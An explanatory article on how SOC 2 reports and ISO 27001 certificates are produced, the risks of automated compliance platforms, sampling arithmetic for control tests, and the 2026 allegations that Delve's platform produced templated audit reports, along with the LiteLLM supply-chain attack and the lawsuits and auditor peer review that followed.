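# Automated compliance attestation and the risk of hollow AI safety audits

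## How a company gets a security report or certificate

In compliance attestation, a company asks an outside examiner to sign a statement that the company's account of itself is fair. The account may concern its finances, pollution, handling of customer data or, lately, the dangers of its AI models. The two main documents in information security are the SOC 2 report, which US accountants issue, and the certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard. Both concern a company's controls, the specific practices it uses to prevent or catch failures. One such control is closing a departing employee's accounts within a day.

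Software now assembles much of the evidence behind these documents. By June 2022, investors had put more than $200 million into the companies that sell it, as the auditor Pierce noted in *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools* (2022). There are now dozens of vendors, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The worry is that an attestation can be hollow, signed and correctly formatted but with no real checks behind it. That worry grew in 2026, when an anonymous publication accused the compliance startup Delve of producing hundreds of reports without real checks, which Delve disputes. The accusation came as AI developers were beginning to use outside auditors of their own.

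Buyers ask for these documents because they remain responsible for the work they outsource. A hospital that rents scheduling software puts patient data on the supplier's servers, but its managers still answer to boards, regulators and customers for what happens there, as the accounting firm KPMG points out in *SOC2* (2025). The hospital cannot inspect every supplier, and a supplier with a thousand customers cannot host an inspection for each one. It is much cheaper to do one examination and send the report to all of them.

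The buyer sees the report but not the auditor's working papers, and an auditor who did little work can write the same report as a diligent one. A year without a breach may reflect good luck rather than good controls, and a careful company can still suffer a break-in, so the buyer cannot readily judge the audit's quality even after relying on it. Economists call such a service a credence good. Many buyers also have little reason to assess the audit, since they want a document on file so that a contract can go ahead. The examined company also chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement called "auditee pays".

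People who read many audit reports can notice when a firm gives its clients nearly identical ones. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are so alike that in any five only the client's logo differs. A purchasing manager who has only one report cannot make that comparison.

### A SOC 2 examination, step by step

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, runs the System and Organization Controls (SOC) scheme, and only a licensed accountant may sign a SOC report. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, obtained a report on its own testing platform. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a useful example because it is public.

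Before any auditor arrives, management chooses which services and systems to include, the type of report, the period it covers and how to treat suppliers. METR included its production platform and left out developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts. It hosts the platform on Amazon's cloud, and the auditor did not examine Amazon's controls. These choices are ordinary, but a reader who skips the scope pages could easily think the auditor examined everything.

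Management then writes a description of the system (infrastructure, software, people, data, procedures) and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The auditor later gives an opinion on those claims.

The auditor assesses the company against the Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A company can choose one category or several, and METR chose only security. The criteria are broad. For example, under criterion CC6.2 in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a company removes a user's credentials once the user is no longer authorised, but the criterion sets no deadline. Below each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", which are hints about what usually matters.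 Neither the company nor the auditor has to address every one. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and its *Audit & Assurance* page includes an October 2026 proposal to update the criteria themselves.

Each company writes its own controls. When someone leaves METR, its operations staff must close their access to all in-scope systems within three days. Another company could promise one day, or thirty. The auditor has to decide first whether the promise is good enough for the risk, and then whether the company keeps it. The first question is harder, and an auditor in a hurry can skip it and test only whether the company keeps its promise.

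Auditors have four main ways to test a control. For the leaver control, they could ask the manager whether staff close accounts on time (inquiry), watch someone close one (observation), read the log entries for particular leavers (inspection), or take the list of leavers and repeat the check themselves (re-performance). Inquiry gives the auditor the company's own claim a second time, and KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) treats heavy reliance on it as a warning sign. The paper rates inspection and re-performance as generally more persuasive than observation or inquiry.

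An exception is a case in which a control failed. *The Top Ten Most Common SOC 2 Exceptions*, which the accounting firm Schneider Downs drew from its own audits, ranks late removal of leavers' access first. When an auditor finds one such account, KPMG (2024) advises management to check all the other leavers, see whether another control (such as a periodic access review) would have caught the lapse, and find out whether anyone used the account. Management may include its response in the report, but the response is unaudited. In the report on CDCK (2026), the company behind the Discourse forum software, for example, the auditor expressly gives no opinion on management's responses.

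Finally, the auditor weighs the exceptions and gives an opinion on whether the company's claims hold "in all material respects". A company can have a few exceptions and still get a favourable opinion. Serious exceptions lead to a qualified opinion, which names the part that fails, or an adverse opinion. The accounting firm AAFCPAs says in *Understanding SOC Automation* that perfect results can raise concern, because most organisations have some exceptions.

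A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of an organization's controls on a single date. METR's report is Type I, and its auditor concluded that the controls as of August 1, 2025 were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively. The examination did not cover whether they did. A Type II report (the AICPA writes "type 2") also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the tests and their results. The period varies. The cloud company ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers twelve months, while the travel firm ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), with the same words on its cover, covers three.

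Companies often wrongly advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is an accountant's examination with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. The accountant gives an opinion on the scope the company chose. There is no certificate or pass mark, as the platform vendor Drata concedes in *SOC 2 Certification or Attestation*. Pawlicki objects to badges because they imply that every holder did the same thing. One company may have had a single category examined on one day, and another may have had all five categories examined over a year.

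### ISO 27001: a certificate with a chain above it

A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for information security management systems. Such a system is the set of routines managers use to find risks, decide what to do about them and check the results.

The company first defines the scope of that system, which may be the whole firm or one product. It then assesses its risks and chooses controls. It compares these with the 93 controls in Annex A of the 2022 edition and records in a Statement of Applicability which of the 93 it uses and why it leaves out the rest. It also has to audit itself and report the results to its management.

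Then the company hires a certification body, a firm that audits against the standard. In the first stage, auditors mostly review documents and check whether the company is ready for the second. In the second stage, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own system. They record failures as nonconformities. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it gets a certificate, but it usually needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one.

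The certificate lasts three years. The certification body returns for surveillance audits, normally once a year, which cover only part of the system. It then does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial, partly by sending assessors to watch some of its audits. An accredited certification body may not act as a consultant on a management system that it certifies. ISO publishes the standard but does not issue certificates. In most countries a firm can sell ISO 27001 certificates without accreditation, so the accreditation body named on a certificate matters more than the ISO name.

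SOC 2 has no such accreditation layer. It relies on the accountant's licence and on peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's work. But a SOC 2 report gives the buyer far more to read than an ISO certificate, which is typically a page or two with a short scope statement. A Type II report sets out each control, test and result. In both schemes, the examined company pays its examiner.

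### Where the software enters

A compliance platform is software that collects evidence from a company's systems and prepares it for an auditor. METR lists one, Vanta, among its tools. These platforms connect to a company's cloud accounts, staff directory and similar services, read their settings and logs at intervals, and show the results on a dashboard. They also supply draft policies and ready-made lists of controls, and remind staff about manual tasks such as background checks. The auditor can log in to collect the evidence.

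| Step | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | What software can properly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Management sets it; the auditor judges whether it misleads | The company sets it; the certification body reviews it | List the systems it can see |
| Controls | Management chooses; the auditor judges the design | The company justifies its choices in the Statement of Applicability | Offer templates and match controls to criteria |
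| Evidence | The company supplies it; the auditor checks where it came from | The same, with interviews | Pull settings, logs and records of finished tasks |
| Tests | The auditor picks methods and samples | The certification body's auditors pick them | Compare whole lists and flag mismatches |
| Conclusion | The accountant's opinion | The certification body's decision | Nothing |

Reading settings and logs is better than the older method, in which clients sent auditors dozens of screenshots of their own choosing, but it has limits. Pierce warns that the dashboard may show old data if a connection breaks, and if the company never connected a system that is in scope, the auditor reviews evidence about the wrong ones. Pierce also describes a tool that gave auditors access lists as CSV files, a plain-text format that anyone can edit after the export. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) adds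 the problem of coverage. A tool can confirm that encryption is on for every database it monitors, but someone still has to check whether it monitors every database that matters.

The auditor remains responsible for scope, tests and conclusions, partly because most vendors are not accounting firms and so cannot legally attest to anything. These steps also need someone who can tell the client that the evidence is insufficient. Some vendors refer their customers to a network of accounting firms, and Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists terms that can threaten an auditor's independence: exclusive referral deals, deadlines set by the vendor, and bundles in which the vendor also sets the audit fee. Pawlicki describes vendors who allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports for an accountant who took no part in the work.

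Most of these critics have a commercial interest in the matter. KPMG, AAFCPAs and Pierce's firm perform examinations and lose business to cheaper rivals, and the AICPA represents accountants. Vendors answer that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The critics' interests are a reason to give somewhat less weight to their general claim that cheap reports are bad, and none of these sources has measured how many reports are poor. Their narrower points about editable files and unmonitored databases are valid regardless of who makes them.

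### One control, with numbers

Suppose a large company promises to close employees' accounts within a day of their leaving, but 100 (5%) of the 2,000 who left during the year can still log in. The auditor picks 25 of the 2,000 at random from the personnel list and checks each person's accounts.

Each draw has a 95% chance of landing on a leaver whose accounts staff closed properly. The chance that all 25 do is

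0.95^25 ≈ 0.28.

An honest auditor with a fair sample therefore reports no exceptions a little more than one time in four, while 100 accounts stand open. (For a company with only 200 leavers the exact figure is slightly lower, about 25%, because the sample uses up more of the list.)

The chance of missing a failure depends heavily on how common the failure is. If 20% of leavers kept their access, a sample of 25 would miss it only 0.4% of the time. At 1%, it would miss it 78% of the time. Sampling therefore usually catches a control that fails often but can easily miss one that fails rarely. This is a problem in security, where one forgotten administrator account may be enough for a breach. At the original 5% failure rate, the auditor needs to sample 59 leavers to bring the chance of a miss down to 5%, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4. If the auditor inspects only one case, which KPMG calls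 a "test of one", the chance of a miss is 95%.

A platform that reads both the personnel list and the account directory can check all 2,000 leavers, which eliminates sampling error. This is probably the strongest argument for automation. However, the check is complete only if the personnel list includes everyone (contractors are often missing) and every system with accounts is connected to the platform.

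Now suppose that nobody closed any accounts on time and someone typed 2,000 false closing dates into the record. Every entry the auditor samples will look clean, so the chance of missing the failure is 1 whether the auditor checks 25 entries or all 2,000. The arithmetic above holds only if the records describe what happened. No sample size is large enough to catch evidence fabrication, which means creating or altering records to show work that nobody did. To catch it, the auditor has to check a source the forger did not alter, such as the live directory or a log that the company cannot edit. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) describes this as tracing controls to source systems, and warns that tools do not verify whether the picture they assemble is accurate.

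### Three kinds of hollow attestation

An attestation is hollow if no real control or no real test supports its conclusion, or if the test has little to do with the risk. The leaver control can go wrong in each of these ways.

The control may be missing. For example, a company downloads a policy that promises to close accounts within a day, and managers approve it, but nobody closes any accounts. Pierce has seen a milder version of this in clients who buy a platform because they need a SOC 2 report and then never fix the gaps it flags.

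The auditor may not have done the test. Staff might close every account on time, but the auditor only asked the manager, or signed a draft that somebody else had written. The report may be entirely true, but the buyer has learned nothing from it, because the auditor would have signed the same page if the accounts had stayed open.

A test can also be irrelevant. Suppose a company closes email accounts within an hour when someone leaves, and the auditor carefully checks 25 of them, but the customer database is protected by a shared password that every former engineer knows. Every sentence in the report is accurate, but former engineers can still get into the database. KPMG gives a subtler example from software development. An auditor confirms that the rules against unreviewed code changes are switched on, but staff can switch them off and on again at will. The auditor should have checked whether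 anyone monitors when the rules are switched off.

Fabrication usually hides a missing control or a missing test. An examiner has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from one conclusion over another, and this can lead to any of these three problems. An auditor who depends on a platform for referrals has reason to test lightly and to accept a scope that leaves out likely problems.

Irrelevant tests more often come from checklist drift, in which auditors gradually come to complete a fixed list instead of judging risk. This can happen without anyone lying. A template fits most clients fairly well, the auditor stops asking whether it fits this one, and the list stays the same while the business changes. KPMG's *Beyond compliance* gives the example of a company that starts using AI, a change that an auditor with a "checklist mentality" may miss. Drift is also harder to catch afterwards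 than forgery. Comparing a forged log with the live system will expose the forgery, but a second auditor who works from the same list will repeat the same tests and get the same clean results.

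## Delve: reports allegedly written before the audit

In 2023 two students, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to start Delve, which sells a compliance platform. They first built software that writes up doctors' notes, then moved to compliance after running into trouble with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator took them on, and in July 2025 the investment firm Insight Partners led a $32 million funding round, according to DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), the anonymous investigation that later accused the company. Delve's valuation reached $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The company claims more than 1,700 customers in its *Response to Misleading Claims*.

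DeepDelver, who worked for one of Delve's customers, recalls a sales call on which Delve's staff promised that SOC 2 would take about 10 hours of work instead of the usual hundreds. The price started at $15,000. When the customer mentioned a competitor, it fell to $6,000, including ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (a hired attempt to break into the company's systems).

In late December 2025, several hundred customers received an anonymous email. The sender said that Delve had left a spreadsheet on Google's servers open to anyone, that the spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports, and that Delve had written those reports itself. Kaushik, the chief executive, soon wrote to customers and conceded that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports. But he called the email AI-generated and its claims false, and assured customers that their audit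 reports were still valid. Delve also published an account of its audit process, in which, according to DeepDelver, it stated that no two reports were the same.

By then someone had copied the files. DeepDelver compared notes with people at other customer companies and published the results in March 2026, with links to the spreadsheet and the reports. The earliest archived copy dates from March 19, and Inc. reported that Delve published its first rebuttal on March 20. Readers can check the text of the files, though not DeepDelver's identity.

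### From trust page to signature

Delve customers could allegedly publish a trust page, a public web page listing a company's security measures for prospective buyers, before they had put any of those measures in place. DeepDelver found a complete page at the first login, with every control ticked. The page also listed a penetration test, but the customer later ran only an automated vulnerability scan. DeepDelver then collected 322 public trust pages of Delve customers that listed SOC 2 alone, and 321 of them had the same 51 controls. These pages did not come from the leak, so an outsider could repeat the count. The count shows that Delve filled the pages from one list, but it is weak evidence about the audits because the pages are advertising that no auditor signs.

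Inside the platform, the customer found policies, forms and checklists that Delve had already filled in. The board-meeting form had fields for attendees, a date, minutes and an approver. The minutes field already contained about a page of headings and short bullet points on budgets, risk, hiring and succession, with gaps for action items and the next meeting's date. That text alone is closer to an agenda than to a forgery, but it becomes fabricated evidence when someone enters a date for a meeting that never took place. DeepDelver admits that the author's company did this, and says that Delve's customer-success staff recommended accepting the default text.

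Other forms worked similarly. The risk assessment came with ten ready-made risks. A security exercise described three imaginary incidents and suggested responses, with instructions for customers to modify the responses or write their own. A careful customer could have used these forms honestly. The allegation is that Delve built and sold the product for customers who would click "accept", and that its auditors never objected.

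According to DeepDelver, some employees at their company had not completed their security tasks before the observation period began. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve's own staff then marked these employees' training, laptop checks and background checks as passed and attached the same boilerplate evidence to each person. If this is true, Delve itself fabricated evidence, which the template defence does not cover. But the allegation rests on one anonymous person's account of one company's records.

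The next step was a draft report, to which the customer added only a signature, a few paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and a chart of key roles. Some of the leaked drafts contained the auditor's opinion, the test procedures and the results before the customer had supplied any of these items. In a proper examination, the auditor writes those parts after doing the tests. The licence number of Accorp, the audit firm Delve used most for SOC 2, also already appeared under the opinion. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the allegations that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended and that controls passed although evidence for access reviews, logging or incident-response tests was missing.

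An audit firm then signed the report. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's customers over the previous six months went to Accorp or to Gradient, a firm used for ISO 27001, and argues that both operate from India behind nominal US addresses. The location matters if Delve told customers that the auditors were American, but it does not make an audit bad. The price is better evidence of an audit's quality. DeepDelver asked Gradient for a quote and negotiated an offer of both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, which is cheap for an accountant, that pays for about 20 hours of work across the two audits.

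One report in the investigation came from another firm, Prescient Assurance, which audited Lovable, a well-known AI start-up and Delve customer. According to DeepDelver, the report had Delve's stock system description and list of controls, and Prescient accepted the stock board minutes as evidence. But the opinion, tests and results were specific to Lovable. So an auditor could start from Delve's text and still write its own tests, even if some of the evidence it saw was poor.

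### What the leaked files have in common

DeepDelver looked for copied text by converting the reports to plain text and searching them for particular sentences. Copied text is hard to find by reading two reports side by side, because a longer company name or a bigger logo pushes the rest of the text onto different pages.

| What the search found | Number of files |
|---|---|
| All files in the set | 575 |
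| ISO 27001 forms | 81 |
| SOC 2 reports | 494 |
| SOC 2 reports with the same sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" | 493 of 494 |
| SOC 2 reports with the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies | 492 of 494 |
| SOC 2 reports that are Type II | 259 |
| Type II reports with the same four "could not be tested" findings | 259 of 259 |

The number of affected customers is probably somewhat lower than 494, which is the number of files. DeepDelver's examples include test documents and repeated attempts at one company's report.

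The test entries are the best evidence of how the files were produced. In one spreadsheet row, someone typed "g" into nearly every field and properly entered only the name of the cloud host, Render. The matching draft has "g" where the company's name should be, including on the page that contains the auditor's own report. Another row has "sdf" and similar random keystrokes, which also appear in its draft. A few cells contain script error messages. The drafts also change in batches. One sentence begins with "The" in drafts from early August 2025 onward, but not in earlier ones.

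All this points strongly to a script that merged a few fields into a master document. The concern is that the master document included the auditor's tests and results. Plenty of honest paperwork, such as leases and solicitors' engagement letters, is otherwise produced in the same way.

The one report without the stock sentences was for Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company. Duos Edge wrote its own detailed description of its systems, yet DeepDelver found the same controls, tests and results in its report as in all the others. The description included many measures that nobody tested, so an auditor who had designed tests around Duos Edge's systems would almost certainly have produced a different report.

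Some of the faults are visible in a single report. In the Accorp Type II reports, management asserts that the examination covers all five Trust Services categories, but the tests cover only security, which a buyer could spot by checking the first pages against the last. The drafts also have nearly the same network description whether the customer used Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, with only the provider's name changed.

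How much this proves depends on the final reports. Typing "no exceptions noted" into a draft as a placeholder would be bad practice, but the auditor could still do the tests and correct the results. DeepDelver compared drafts with the finished reports that customers had posted, and found that the only difference was Accorp's digital signature. DeepDelver shows this comparison for the payments company Ziina and the start-up Cluely, and asserts the same of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If so, the auditors may have tested hundreds of companies and found that every result matched the template, but it is much more likely that they did not change the results to fit what they found. The auditors' working papers would still be needed to settle whether they did any testing at all.

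### The odds of 259 identical findings

The four findings that recur in every Type II report concern security incidents, changes among key staff, cyber insurance and the deletion of a departing customer's data. An auditor can properly report that a control "could not be tested" if, for instance, no customer left during the period and there was no deletion to inspect. But the auditor apparently wrote this for every client, which needs explaining.

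Suppose each of the 259 clients independently had a 90% chance of losing no customer during its observation period. The chance that none of them lost one is

0.9^259 ≈ 1.4 × 10^-12,

or about one in 700 billion. But if each client had a 99% chance, the result is quite different:

0.99^259 ≈ 0.07.

If each client had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance of 259 clean results would be about 7%, which is unlikely but possible. For an even chance, each client would need a 99.7% chance of keeping all its customers. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade site, calls the probability of such uniformity "effectively zero", which is true if each client's chance is 90% but not if it is 99%. The observation periods were often only three months long, and a young company with two customers, or none, could easily lose none in that time. The clients were probably not fully independent either, since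 a good quarter for one software start-up is often a good quarter for others, and this makes 259 clean results more likely.

Adding the finding about key staff makes coincidence harder to believe. If each client also had a 99% chance of no significant staff change, independently of its customers, the chance that all 259 would have neither event falls to about 0.5%. A 99% chance seems too high for start-ups.

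The finding on cyber insurance is stronger evidence than any of these probabilities. An auditor can check whether a company has cyber insurance by asking to see the policy. Yet all 259 reports state that the control could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents. That reason is irrelevant to whether the company is insured, and the sentence is missing a verb ("because there no cyber incidents"). An auditor might write this once, but it is not plausible that an auditor arrived at the same irrelevant reason and the same missing word separately for 259 clients.

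Because the findings came from a template, the report has no value as evidence. That doesn't mean any particular client was insecure, and the copied sentences are true of a client that really had no incidents and lost no customers. The leaver control from the previous section shows how copying removes the evidence. Suppose a buyer thinks that 80% of suppliers close leavers' accounts reliably, and that the other 20% fail to do so for one leaver in five. A bad supplier would pass a real test of 25 leavers only 0.4% of the time, so a clean result should raise the buyer's confidence in a supplier from 80% to about 99.9%. If the clean result is part of the template, good and bad suppliers both get it every time, and the buyer's confidence should stay at 80% (or fall slightly, if careless companies are more likely to choose a vendor that asks little of them).

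DeepDelver provides evidence from one client, the author's own company. According to this account, the company had no independent directors, real board meetings, contractors, cyber insurance or daily backups. Yet its Type II report recorded satisfactory tests of independent board members, regular meetings, contractors' confidentiality agreements and daily backups. The auditor also reported seeing staff computers scanned every day, although employees had only uploaded screenshots of their laptop settings once. If this account is accurate, the report was false for that company. Delve's process took about 4 hours, plus 2 hours per employee, while doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours.

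Some large customers of DeepDelver's company filed the report without reading it. Others asked for the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to send. DeepDelver also admits that the company knowingly let false answers stand in security questionnaires. This admission hurts the author's credibility somewhat, but it is also embarrassing, which gives the author less reason to invent it.

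### Delve's answer

Delve denies all of this, arguing mainly that it does not issue audit reports. It says customers use the platform to organise their evidence and may choose any auditor, including one from Delve's network of accredited firms. According to Delve, licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final reports and opinions. Delve denies that the firms in its network are certification mills and says other compliance platforms use them too. In a further notice, Delve says it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports.

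Delve also argues that similarity between reports is normal because most platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on published standards. It says that the templates came from the auditors, and that the board minutes, policies and forms were "starting points only", which customers had to review, change and complete. Delve says it has more than 120 automated integrations and related services, while DeepDelver counted 14.

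In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik describes a "coordinated, targeted cyberattack" in which someone bought Delve's service under false pretences, took internal data, including the audit-tracking spreadsheet, and used it for a smear campaign. He says the posts mix fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. He points out, for example, that DeepDelver dismisses Delve's AI but also reports that it answered 70% of a security questionnaire. The Tech reported that the founders made the same case in a video on April 3.

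Parts of this defence are sound. Delve did not sign the reports, and the accountant who signs an opinion is responsible for it. Shared controls and policies are common in this industry. Near-identical reports are apparently not rare either, as the auditor Terry O'Brien complained of firms whose reports differ only in the logo. But the defence is much weaker for the test results, because two companies can adopt the same rule about closing accounts but should not have the same test result before anyone has tested either of them. If the auditors supplied the template, as Delve says, they bear some of the blame, but the results are no more reliable.

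Delve's own description of the process gives some support to the accusation. Delve says customers receive a draft report to edit, and "next" the auditors test the controls. A draft at that stage could reasonably contain the system description and the list of controls, but the leaked drafts also contained an opinion and results, and Delve does not explain why in its response.

The complaint about an attack deserves some weight. DeepDelver admits to looking through the platform's internal data requests and opening a part of the product that DeepDelver's company had not paid for, and rival vendors stood to gain from the story. A malicious source could also leave out evidence that helps Delve. The 494 SOC 2 files cover at most 29% of Delve's 1,700 customers and come from a spreadsheet called "Ongoing Accorp audits", so they are weak evidence about customers who used other auditors. But even if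 someone picked the files for their similarity, hundreds of reports would still have the same results, which selection cannot easily explain. Forgery would be a better defence, but Kaushik had already acknowledged in December that the spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports, and his later statement does not specifically call the report files forgeries.

Kaushik also apologised in that statement. He wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company was removing some audit firms from its network, putting customers in direct contact with their auditors, offering all active customers free re-audits and penetration tests, and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". None of this is an admission of fraud, since a company under this much pressure might do it all just to keep its customers. But the last measure suggests that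 such automation existed, which is hard to reconcile with describing Delve as merely a place where customers store evidence for auditors.

Re-audits may help show how accurate the original reports were. If a different firm examines the same customers and finds most of the controls in place, the original reports will look carelessly prepared but roughly right. If it finds many missing, the harm to buyers was probably larger. The comparison will be imperfect because a re-audit tests the controls as they are now, and customers who read the news had good reason to fix problems first.

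### LiteLLM and the malware

LiteLLM, software that lets programmers reach many companies' AI models through one interface, had used Delve to obtain its security certifications. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages. The malicious code ran every time Python started, searched for passwords and keys, and left a way back in. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but programmers download LiteLLM roughly 3 million times a day, according to WSO2's *Best LiteLLM Alternatives in 2026* (2026), a competitor's blog post. (ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) dates the attack to March 27.)

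The timing made the attack on LiteLLM and the allegations against Delve look connected. Two days after the attack, the news site TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM was a Delve customer. According to Digital Today, TechCrunch then reported on March 30 that LiteLLM had dropped Delve and would seek certification again through another company. LiteLLM chose Vanta, a Delve competitor.

A better certificate would not necessarily have stopped the malware. The attackers had obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, so they could upload what they liked regardless of the company's compliance report. A diligent auditor might have asked who held those credentials and how the company protected them, and LiteLLM might then have tightened its controls. But the audit's scope or sample might also have excluded the credentials. The episode does show how widely a doubtful certificate can circulate.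 LiteLLM displayed its certifications to the programmers who used it, and very few of them can have known which platform or audit firm had produced them.

### The break with Y Combinator and the lawsuit

Around April 3, Y Combinator removed Delve from its public directory. Kocalar wrote the next day that the two had "parted ways", according to Analytics Drift's *Delve Removed from Y Combinator After Fake Compliance Scandal Rocks AI Startup*. In a leaked internal message, Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, reportedly told other founders that the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. The message appears in Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a blog post from a vendor that works with one of Delve's rivals, so it calls for some caution.

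The break is weak evidence about the audits, because Y Combinator had another reason to be unhappy. DeepDelver had also accused Delve of selling an open-source tool as its own work, and the tool's makers belonged to Y Combinator too. Kaushik replied that the tool's licence, Apache 2.0, allows commercial use and that Delve had substantially rebuilt the software. His reply addresses the charge of theft better than the charge that Delve didn't credit the tool's makers.

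Delve's legal trouble came through LiteLLM. On March 31, Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, disclosed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. At least four class actions followed within a week, and the press has reported a fifth. One of them, *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp.*, names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants alongside Mercor. The plaintiffs filed their amended complaint in a federal court in northern Texas on April 5. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, they allege that Delve had been fabricating certifications since about 2023 and that LiteLLM had displayed two of them, a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, to users such as Mercor.

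To win against Delve, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that LiteLLM's certifications were false, that Mercor, which was not itself a Delve customer, relied on them, and that a proper audit would have led to changes that stopped the attack. The last step looks especially hard to prove. The plaintiffs treat LiteLLM's move to Vanta as a tacit admission that Delve's certifications were inadequate, but a company might also change vendors for the sake of appearances after a public security disaster. The complaint adds little independent evidence about the reports. Its figure of at least 494 fabricated reports matches DeepDelver's count of SOC 2 files, which included test documents.

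None of the defendants had been found liable when ComplianceHub.Wiki described the cases in April 2026, and Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, also stresses that the allegations against Delve remain unproven. The lawsuit could still produce evidence that neither side has published. If it reaches discovery, the plaintiffs can seek the auditors' working papers for LiteLLM, which should show which controls the auditors tested, when they tested them, and whether they did so before the results were written.

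## Who checks the auditors: SOC 2 firms and company accounts

Buyers normally cannot see an auditor's working papers without a lawsuit like the one against Delve. In peer review, however, another accounting firm reads some of a SOC 2 firm's files every few years. Auditors of companies listed on US stock markets face a stricter check by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress set up in 2002. Its inspectors read the auditors' files and publish many of the results. The PCAOB has no power over SOC 2 work.

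### How one accounting firm reviews another

An accounting firm needs peer review to keep its AICPA membership and, in nearly all states, its licence. The AICPA requires a review every three years. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026), a newly enrolled firm can sign SOC 2 reports for 18 months before its first review is due. Each later review is due three years and six months after the previous review's year-end.

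The firm chooses and pays its reviewer, so "auditee pays" applies to the auditors too. The reviewer studies the firm's quality control system, which covers how the firm accepts clients, assigns staff and checks work before a partner signs. The reviewer then reads a selection of files to see whether the system works. Some types of work are "must-select", so the reviewer has to look at them if the firm does any. These include SOC 1 reports, which cover controls that affect a customer's own financial statements, and can include SOC 2 reports.

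A review ends in one of three ratings. A firm passes if its system gives reasonable assurance that its work meets professional standards. It passes with deficiencies if the system is generally sound but has particular faults, such as files with too little evidence for the opinion, or partners who review each other's work. It fails if the system is badly designed or the firm does not follow it. After a fail, the body that administers the review usually orders corrective steps, such as extra training or an outside check on reports before they go out. The firm can normally keep signing reports in the meantime.

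### What the public records show

Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells a compliance platform and recommends auditors to its customers. His study came out in March 2026, a week after DeepDelver's article about Delve, and covers 24,041 firms in the AICPA's public peer review file. Of the 9,083 firms that show a rating, 84.6% passed, 10.3% passed with deficiencies and 5.1% failed. Another 13,087 had completed a review but kept the rating private. Results are confidential unless a firm opts in, does government audits or joins one of the AICPA's quality centres. The remaining 1,871 firms had no completed review.

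Rubbinaccio identified 261 of the firms as SOC 2 auditors.

| Peer review status, March 2026 | SOC 2 firms |
|---|---|
| Pass, made public | 193 |
| Rating hidden | 31 |
| Last review more than three years old | 17 |
| No completed review | 9 |
| Pass with deficiencies | 7 |
| Fail | 4 |

Of the 204 firms with a recent public rating, about 95% passed, compared with 84.6% of accounting firms in general. But the study probably understates how many SOC 2 firms hide their results. Rubbinaccio found the 261 firms by checking auditor directories and searching 19,083 peer review documents for mentions of SOC. A firm that hides its rating has no such document online, so he could find it only through the directories. Among all 24,041 firms, 54% hide their rating, compared with 12% of the SOC 2 firms in the study.

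The 17 old reviews also range widely. Some were still within the deadline, while one firm's latest review was more than thirteen years old.

Secureframe has an interest here, since it tells customers that it has vetted the auditors it recommends, partly by looking up their peer reviews. But the records are public, so anyone can repeat the count. It is harder to judge what a pass shows about a firm's SOC 2 work, because the rating covers the firm's whole accounting practice and the reviewer may have read only one SOC 2 file.

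### The AICPA's warnings in 2026

The AICPA's campaign began before DeepDelver's article. On February 1, its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, published a warning about vendors that promise "fast and easy" SOC reports. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, complained that vendors try to dictate how accountants do an examination without understanding the standards. He also described "intense fee pressures" on mid-sized firms. The article raised the possibility that a few small firms with hardly any SOC specialists were signing large numbers of reports. Jeff Cook, another member of the group, said people should tell state boards of accountancy about firms that ignore the standards.

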